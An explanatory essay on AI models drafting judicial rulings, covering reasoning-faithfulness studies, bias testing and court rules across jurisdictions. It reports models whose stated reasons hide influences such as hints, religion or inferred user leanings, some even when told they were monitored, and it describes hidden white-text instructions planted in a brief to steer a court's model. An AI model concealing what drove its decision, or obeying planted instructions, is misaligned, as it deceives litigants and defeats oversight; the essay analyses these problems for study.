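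In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on models that grade writing. Six older models chose the better of two texts and gave a reason. When the texts answered factual questions, GPT-4o was 30 percentage points more likely to choose a text labelled as new (2025) against a rival labelled as old (1950) than the same text with the labels swapped. Its reasons never mentioned the dates. A date can reasonably suggest whether a factual answer is out of date, but Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 percentage points on creative writing and never mentioned the dates either. The models had to keep their reasons short, which may partly explain why they left the dates out.

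### Whether newer models do better

Young gave 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, compared with 39% in Anthropic's study, but Young used more explicit hints and more generous scoring, so the difference may not show progress. Within Young's test, the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models did better than the older ones from the same companies.

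Users often see only a summary of the reasoning, or just the final answer. Young therefore also searched the reasoning and the answers separately for words that referred to the hint. The table compares this cruder measure with the main one for five of the models.

| Model | Faithfulness rate | Reasoning refers to the hint | Answer refers to the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 95.5% | 72.5% |
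| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 59.5% | 29.8% |

The newer DeepSeek model's reasoning is more faithful than R1's, but its answers are much less informative when read without the reasoning. A litigant who receives a model-written ruling sees only the answer.

Whether a model's reasoning discloses an influence also depends on how the model learns of it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked 15 open-weight models questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received evidence of the user's leanings, either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails, from which they had to infer them. This evidence came either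 in the user's message or through a tool that fetches documents. When answers matched the user's leanings, every model's reasoning was less likely to mention a decision to tailor the answer if the model had to infer the leanings or got them through a tool. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Warning the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them disclose the tailoring more often.

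Court tools get most of their material this way. If the Los Angeles drafting program inferred from samples of a judge's writing that she usually sides with employers, it might slant its draft to suit her. These results suggest that its reasoning would be less likely to show this influence than if she had stated her view in the request. Nobody seems to have tested this with judges.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that hint tests become uninformative as stronger models stop following the hints. They instead measure whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. If observers predict correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, their error rate falls from 20% to 14%, so the explanation has removed 30% of their errors. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and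 Gemini 3 Pro, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, which suggests that models have some information about their own decision rules.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five observer models. For the strongest models, the figure was about 6% to 8%. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It let the car go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men. The first explanation sounds like a neutral rule, and only the second run shows that the model was not following it.

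The newer results are more encouraging than the 25% and 39% in Anthropic's study, but they do not show steady improvement. Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between model size and faithfulness among the commercial models, and developers have since released stronger models.

### Naming the law and applying it

*Cited but Not Consulted* (Sadhu, Arora and Seth, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on legal tasks by keeping the facts the same and changing the legal provision. In the paper's example, prison staff read a prisoner's private medical letters without consent. The model has to say whether this violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and then whether it violated Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should answer yes for Article 8 and no for Article 3.

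Across the four tasks, the models named the right authority in 67% to 100% of responses. On the human rights cases and a similar task with US Supreme Court opinions, the verdict changed with the authority only 30% to 77% of the time. Some of the unchanged verdicts were correct, since a prison can violate both articles or neither. The 12 questions about confidentiality agreements are a fairer comparison because their correct answer does change with the clause, and the verdict changed in 50% to 67% of those cases.

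Sadhu and colleagues conclude that naming an authority is a poor sign that the verdict depends on it. But a model could produce the same figures by misreading the clause, even if its reasoning faithfully reported that misreading. The models got 58% to 77% of the confidentiality questions right. If a model is right 70% of the time on each of two questions with opposite answers, and its errors are independent, its verdict changes only when it gets both right or both wrong, which happens 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²).

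In another task, the researchers replaced the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their answer in at most 22% of cases. This is weak evidence too, because a lawyer could also work out the answer from the rest of the passage. The study used about 30 cases per task and mostly small models, so it can't settle whether models' legal reasoning is faithful. It does show that citing the right article is little evidence that a model applied it properly.

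### Justifying a decision and explaining its cause

The main objection to all these tests is that courts do not promise a faithful account of how they reached a decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) adopts from earlier work a distinction between an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, and a justification, which gives reasons that make it acceptable. According to *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), a justification should set out the facts and the relevant provisions and connect them in a logical argument that the person affected and any supervising body can examine. A judge can meet these requirements without recounting the thoughts that led to the decision.

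Judges have long said that the reasons given in an opinion can differ from the reasoning that produced the decision. In *The Judgment Intuitive*, Hutcheson (1929) described how he decided hard cases as a federal trial judge in Texas. He studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch. He distinguished the decision from "the apologia for that decision", which he wrote afterwards. In one patent case, his hunch was that the device was a real invention, and the opinion he then wrote to support that hunch satisfied the lawyers on both sides.

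In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) argue from psychological research that people make most decisions unconsciously and find the reasons later. They say that if we accept this from judges, we can accept it from a program. They propose a system in which one part suggests a result from patterns in past cases and another looks for a legal justification for it. If the second part cannot find one, the system rejects the result and tries again.

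Slosser and Olsen (2025), in *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, make a similar argument about public authorities. They write that only the quality of the justifying reasons matters, and that those reasons belong to the institution, not to whoever wrote them. They are responding to critics who say that the law requires the reasons an official actually considered, and that officials, unlike opaque programs, can give those reasons when asked.

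The objection is convincing when the law gives one answer. In the Wyoming version of the car accident case, Parker can check the rule and the place herself, so what went on inside the judge or the model makes no difference to her.

### What a sound justification can hide

When the law allows more than one result, as it may on the employer's motion, checking the opinion's justification can't show whether an irrelevant fact decided between them. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) says that an unfaithful explanation in law can make biased or arbitrary patterns look principled. Brożek and colleagues' proposed system would reject results that nobody could justify, but it would let through a biased choice between two defensible ones.

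The actual cause of a decision already matters in discrimination law. In the age discrimination case, the employer can point to two years of falling sales, which would justify dismissing someone. The employee still wins if she proves that she would have kept her job had she been younger. It would be odd for a court to examine whether the employer's stated reasons were its real ones and then insist that nobody may examine the court's reasons in the same way.

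Human judges have hidden biases too, as the war-crimes experiment suggests, and a model trained on their opinions learns only the "official story" of how they decide. But one judge's bias affects only her own cases, and another judge may not share it. If every court in a state used the same model, a bias that changed four results in every 100 would do so across the whole state, and an appeals court that consulted the same model might repeat the bias. However, if somebody looks for it, one bias in one model is easier to find and correct than different biases in hundreds of judges.

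### Running the case again with one fact changed

Researchers test whether a fact influences a model's verdicts by giving it many files in two versions that differ only in that fact. Some verdicts will change at random, but random changes should go in both directions about equally often. Suppose a model decides each of 1,000 bail applications twice, once with a Christian name and once with a Muslim name. In 60 applications it grants bail only to the Christian, and in 20 only to the Muslim. The difference is 40 applications, or four percentage points, and chance would almost never produce such an uneven split. Someone who read all 2,000 decisions might still find nothing wrong with any of them.

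*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. In 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, the reasoning cited religion only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one version and said that his creditworthiness outweighed them in the other, though each decision looks reasonable when read alone.

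For *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) altered the facts of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and asked 16 models to sentence the defendants. They varied 65 factors that should not affect a sentence, such as the defendant's ethnicity, the defence lawyer's sex and whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases where a factor could be legally relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. They found bias across the models, most strongly for personal characteristics, and newer models were not significantly fairer. The study measured sentences, so it shows that these factors influenced the models but not whether the models' reasons disclosed that influence.

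A changed name may suggest class or nationality as well as religion, so researchers using this method may not know which one the model responded to. They can also find only the biases they test for. Arcuschin and colleagues reduced the second problem by having another model read 30 sample files for each task and suggest factors to vary. This identified factors that earlier manual studies had missed, such as how formally an applicant wrote.

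An employee suing her employer could ask for the same check on her own case. Suppose the model recommended a ruling for the employer in 30 of 50 runs on the original file, but in only 18 of 50 after the sentence about her religion was removed. That would be fairly good evidence that her religion had counted against her, and she could not have found that evidence in the opinion. But she could run the check only if the court had kept a full record of what it gave the model and the same version of the model was still available.

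## Rules for judges' use of AI in the European Union, Brazil, Quebec and the US federal courts

A litigant who wants to rerun her case with one fact changed needs a record of what the court gave its model, and the rules for judges determine whether the court has to keep one. The rules of the European Union, Brazil, Quebec and the US federal courts also differ on whether a model may write reasons. Suppose the judge in the age discrimination case reads the file, decides to grant the employer's motion, has a model draft the reasons, edits the draft and signs it. The table shows how each set of rules would treat this use of the model.

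| Rules | May the model draft the reasons? | Must anyone tell the parties? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU (from December 2027) | Yes, if the tool meets the high-risk requirements | The court, if the tool assists a decision about a person | A national supervisory authority | Possible fines, mainly for the tool's maker |
| Brazil | Yes, on the judge's instructions | No, but the court's own system must log the use | The courts and a national committee | Correction, an audit or a report to another authority |
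| Quebec | The courts advise against it | No | No designated body | No stated penalty |
| US federal courts | Apparently yes | No, but the judge should consider it | Each court or judge | No penalty in the public account |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them, in this case the court. In the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, high-risk systems include tools that help a court with "researching and interpreting facts and the law" or with applying the law to a particular case, and tools that do similar work in arbitration. *Recital 61*, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives the lawmakers' reasons, which include possible bias, errors and opacity, and states that a human must make the final decision.

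Courts may use high-risk systems, but the provider must test and document them and build in automatic logs, which the court must keep for at least six months. That minimum is long enough for most ordinary appeals, but not for a prisoner who challenges a conviction years later.

Article 6, which Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III* reproduces, exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it does only one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or performs a preparatory task. A system that profiles people gets no exemption. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply these exceptions to examples. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret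 the Act authoritatively.

According to the European Commission, a tool that analyses a case and drafts the judgment, "in particular the reasoning part", is high-risk, even for small claims. A tool that only corrects the style of a judgment the judge has written is exempt. If the judge in the example tells the model only who wins, the model has to work out how the law applies to the facts, so the tool is almost certainly high-risk even though she decided first. If she dictates every step of the argument and the model only tidies her sentences, the exemption probably applies.

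The Commission would also exempt a tool that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and lists factual questions the draft doesn't address, as long as it doesn't suggest answers. Such a tool might have reminded the judge about the younger colleague who kept his job. Its role is similar to that of the critic, which Hendrickx recommends for models, and it would face lighter regulation than a drafting tool.

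The Commission is less convincing on timelines. It places a tool that reconstructs a chronology from the evidence outside the high-risk category, on the grounds that the tool organises material without evaluating it. But selecting which of 2,000 emails belong in a chronology involves evaluating their relevance, and a judge working from the chronology may never see the "runway" email if the program leaves it out.

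Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk tools to be designed so that a human can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias. The court must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Neither duty sets a minimum review time or requires the judge to form her own view first, so a court could engage in human-washing by formally complying while its judges only skim the drafts.

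Under Article 86, a person can ask the court for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the court based the decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. In the example, the court could reply that the judge had decided before opening the tool, so the decision was not based on its output. The court could argue similarly that it had no duty to tell the employee about the tool, since that separate duty applies when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about people. If a judge in the EU decides before consulting the model, to avoid anchoring on its answer, the employee might therefore lose her right to learn what the model did.

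The duties for high-risk court tools were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes it as the first formal set of amendments to the Act. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The delay does not appear to cover the part of the Act that contains the right to an explanation, but it does cover the high-risk classification on which that right depends. A litigant who relied on the right before December 2027 would therefore have a weak case.

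After that date, national authorities will supervise the tools, but they may not interfere with judicial work. They can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its duties, while each country decides to what extent public bodies such as courts can be fined. If a court used a tool that broke the rules, the Act does not make its ruling invalid. The losing party would have to argue under national law that the ruling is invalid.

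General chatbots are the hardest to classify because the Act goes by a system's intended purpose, and OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT specifically for judging. Someone who repurposes a general system for a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. It would be strange to treat a judge as ChatGPT's provider because she typed in the facts of a case, but if she isn't treated as one, the strictest rules may not apply to the tools least suited to judging.

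### Brazil

Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, regulates judges' use of AI directly. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça's *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) bans some tools, requires audits and impact assessments for those it classes as high-risk, and treats the rest as low-risk. The banned tools include those that use people's traits or behaviour to predict reoffending as grounds for a ruling. This seems to exclude the risk scores that many American judges see before deciding on bail.

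A tool is high-risk if it weighs evidence in a contested case or draws conclusions about how the law applies to particular facts, including how much to award in damages. A tool that summarises documents is low-risk. A tool that drafts text to help a judge write a ruling is also low-risk, as long as the judge supervises it, settles the final version and gives the instructions the text is based on, especially about the merits.

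The judge in the example can therefore have a model draft her reasons, but it is less clear how much she has to tell it. If she tells it to grant the motion because the "runway" remark was ambiguous and the sales figures were undisputed, she has given it her grounds. If she writes only "grant the motion and explain why", the model has to find the grounds, which looks like the high-risk task of applying law to facts.

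A judge may buy her own subscription to a commercial model if her court does not offer a suitable tool. She must take training, tell her court that she uses the model, and keep confidential documents out of it unless they are anonymised or otherwise protected. She may not use it for high-risk tasks, so she may ask it to write up her decision but not to say who should win. A single conversation can easily drift from one to the other.

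The judge chooses whether to mention the model in her ruling. If it helped with the drafting, the court's internal system must record this automatically for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. But that system may not detect a draft written on a private subscription. The resolution doesn't require the log to contain her prompts, and it calls for tools bought by courts to allow the deletion of prompt histories. This protects privacy, but an auditor could know that a model had helped and be unable to find out how.

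In Brazil, a national committee monitors compliance. It has no disciplinary powers, but it can set deadlines for corrections and report problems to the competent authority. Representatives of lawyers, prosecutors, public defenders and civil society sit on it but cannot vote. Courts must report harmful incidents and their causes to the committee within 72 hours. If a Brazilian court had issued something like the Mississippi order, the committee might have received an explanation within days. Judge Wingate gave one after three months and a letter from a senator. Ramos (2026), in *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre Inteligência Artificial*, asks how far the council's resolutions can bind judges, whose independence the law protects.

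### Quebec

Quebec's appeal court, superior court, provincial court and municipal courts announced joint guidelines on 4 September 2026. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advise judges not to use generative AI to analyse facts, assess credibility, decide a case or write any part of the reasons. The guidelines give the lack of a secure, court-approved tool as one reason for this caution.

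Under the guidelines, a judge may consider using a model to correct, rephrase or translate text she has written, but not a draft judgment. The judge in the example would go against this advice by asking the model for reasons, or by writing them herself and asking it to fix the grammar. Confidentiality seems to explain the restriction on proofreading draft judgments, because the guidelines tell judges not to give an AI tool draft judgments or notes on a current case. The EU treats the same kind of proofreading as harmless.

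Judges may also consider using a model to build a chronology from facts they have already identified, search a specific document or summarise testimony descriptively. The guidelines distinguish "descriptive selection", which reports who said what and in what order, from "normative selection", which determines what is relevant or credible. This distinction is useful for a search or a transcript, but it doesn't hold for a summary. A model that cuts 200 pages of testimony to two has to leave out most of what the witness said, and choosing what to leave out means selecting for relevance.

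Unusually, the guidelines also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions. An employer's lawyer could put a line in white text on a white page instructing any model that reads the brief to stress the falling sales figures. The judge would see nothing odd in the brief or in the model's summary. Suttle and Lillis tested how far models respond to open argument, not to covert manipulation of this kind.

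The guidelines are recommendations, although some of the wording is stricter. They do not require judges to tell the parties that they used AI, and they include no monitoring system or penalties. Judges remain responsible for every fact and citation, even when the tool makes the error. They can use an optional checklist to consider whether they formed their own analysis first, whether they kept a record of it, and whether public confidence would survive if people learned what they had done. The last question is a good test of conscience, but judges answer it privately.

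### The US federal courts

The US federal judiciary sent interim guidance to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025. As the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts described it to Senator Grassley, the guidance cautions against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI, including deciding cases, and urges extreme caution with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users should verify AI output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. The guidance also encourages each court to consider defining the tasks for which staff may use approved tools.

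It is unclear from the description whether writing reasons is a core judicial function. A judge who has already chosen the winner can argue that she has delegated only the writing, but one who believes, as many do, that writing the reasons helps form the decision would read the description as a warning against delegating the writing. The guidance consists of suggestions, so neither judge would face a penalty under it.

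Nothing appears to have replaced the 2025 guidance. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying a Reuters report from September, says the judiciary has never published it. The 24-member task force that wrote it, led by the appeals judge Sidney Thomas, had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, including the guidance. Thomas expected more recommendations within a year, which would then go to the Judicial Conference, the judiciary's policy-making body.

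Formal rulemaking has concentrated on what litigants may put before a court, not on how judges write. In 2025 the judiciary proposed a rule of evidence for machine-generated opinions that a party offers without an expert witness. In November 2026, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were close to shelving their prominent AI rules project, probably this one.

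Individual judges have filled some of the gap. *Chambers Guidelines for Use of Generative AI* (Goddard, 2025) allows Judge Goddard's clerks and interns to use only tools she has approved. They must tell her when they have used one and be ready to explain how. These rules are mandatory, but they require clerks and interns to disclose their use to the judge, not to the parties.

Otherwise the losing party's main protection is an appeal. ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI* reports that a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce decree after finding that the trial judge's order relied on fake cases. Judge Scott Schlegel, who helped write a separate set of guidelines for judges, told the magazine that courts punish lawyers for such mistakes, but "when judges do it, it becomes the law".

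### Whether judges should have to disclose

None of the four sets of rules clearly requires the judge in the example to tell the employee about the model, although Colombia's Constitutional Court requires judges to be open about using one. The main argument for requiring disclosure is that it helps a party challenge the ruling. Invented citations are easy to find without disclosure, but a lawyer who knows that a model wrote a draft can look for omissions and ask whether the judge had decided the case before reading it.

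A bare statement that the court used AI would not help the lawyer much, because it could refer to a spelling correction or to the whole legal analysis. If every ruling carried the same sentence, lawyers would soon ignore it. To make the disclosure useful, the judge would have to name the task and the tool and say whether they had reached a decision before using it. The court would also have to keep the prompts and drafts in case an appeals court needed them.

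Disclosure also has drawbacks. The penalty that Harasta and colleagues found for an AI label is a particular problem for voluntary disclosure, because a judge can avoid it by saying nothing. A duty to disclose that applied to all judges would reduce the advantage of silence, but only if judges thought they might be caught breaking it.

The Brazilian resolution calls for informing the public about AI use, where applicable, without harming the "credibility" of rulings. This seems to treat people's reactions as a reason to tell them less. That concern is reasonable if readers would distrust a ruling only because they overreact to a label. But if they would distrust it because the judge barely read the draft, withholding the information protects the court's perceived legitimacy while harming the litigants.

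Courts can also explain their general practice without labelling individual rulings. In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, published by October 2026, describes how judges use AI and the safeguards that apply. The public can hold the courts to such a statement, and no judge is penalized for it. But the employee can't learn from it whether a model drafted the ruling against her.

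### The comparison with law clerks

The best argument against a duty to disclose AI use is that judges have relied for decades on other people's drafts without disclosing it. A law clerk may write the whole first draft of an opinion, and the parties aren't told that she did or how much of it survived. The judge takes responsibility by signing. If that is enough for a draft by a clerk a year out of law school, it is hard to see why a draft by a model that can draw on more law must be disclosed.

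Courts control clerks in ways that don't carry over to models. A clerk must keep the court's information confidential and stay out of cases in which she has a personal interest. Suppose authors sue OpenAI for copyright infringement and the judge drafts her ruling with ChatGPT. She wouldn't let an OpenAI employee write the draft, but unless she discloses that she used ChatGPT, the authors can't object.

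Disclosing that a model drafted an opinion can also achieve more than disclosing that a clerk did. If the court had kept a full record, a party could have the model write the opinion again with her religion removed from the file, which she could hardly do with a clerk. Clerks' drafts are kept secret partly to protect frank discussion between a judge and her staff. A model doesn't need that protection, although the judge may still want to keep her own tentative thoughts private.

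However, telling the parties early which model a court uses would help a rich litigant test drafts on it until one wins. A court could avoid this by announcing in advance only that it may use a model, and naming the model and version in the ruling. That would work only at first, because regular litigants would soon learn which model the court used. The court would therefore also have to find out how easily advocates can sway the model.

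The comparison with clerks therefore refutes the case for labeling every ruling that a model touched, since the same logic would require labels for clerks' work. Courts could still be required to keep a record of how a model was used and open it when a party points to a specific problem, such as a missing argument or a conflict of interest. Brazil's log could serve this purpose if it included the prompts and parties had a way to request it.

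### Bans and supervised use

A ban on model-written reasons is simple and preserves the discipline of writing them. Editing can't reliably replace that discipline, because an editor starts from an argument that already seems to work. Quebec's advice against drafting with AI has these advantages. A ban on every use of AI would also stop a judge from using it to search 5,000 pages of testimony for a date.

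But a ban is hard to enforce. The intern in Judge Neals's chambers used ChatGPT although both the judge and the law school prohibited it. Jaitley and colleagues surveyed only judges, so their figures don't show how many clerks obey such bans. A ban may also lead staff to use personal accounts, where the court can't check the drafts or what happens to the parties' data.

By 2024, several Quebec judges were using AI tools on their own, without oversight, according to the Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project Summary of Results* (2026). The court responded by setting up a supervised trial. Between December 2025 and March 2026, 22 volunteers, about a ninth of the court's judges, took part, according to its *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). Millán (2025) explains in *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* that they could use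 AI for research, translation and draft judgments but not for deciding cases.

Five months after the trial ended, the joint guidelines advised against using AI for drafting and said that no approved tool was available. Judges who had become used to help with drafts now have to give it up or find it elsewhere. Some will presumably turn to other tools quietly, though nobody has published figures.

Supervised use gives a court more control over the tool and the data. Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* describes how New Jersey's state courts used a commercial model to build a secure internal system that only their own users can access. Such a system should reduce the risk to confidential files. But an approved tool can still write a persuasive draft for the wrong side, so a court also has to supervise how judges use it.

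It could do this with fairly little effort by asking judges to save a short provisional ruling before they request a draft. An auditor could then compare the timestamps of the ruling and the request without reading anyone's deliberations. If a judge uses a model for 100 rulings a year and skips the provisional ruling in 10 of them, a random check of five rulings would catch at least one lapse about 42% of the time, and a check of 20 about 90% of the time. A judge could still type a hasty guess to satisfy the auditor, but she would at least have to commit to an answer before the model produced a draft.
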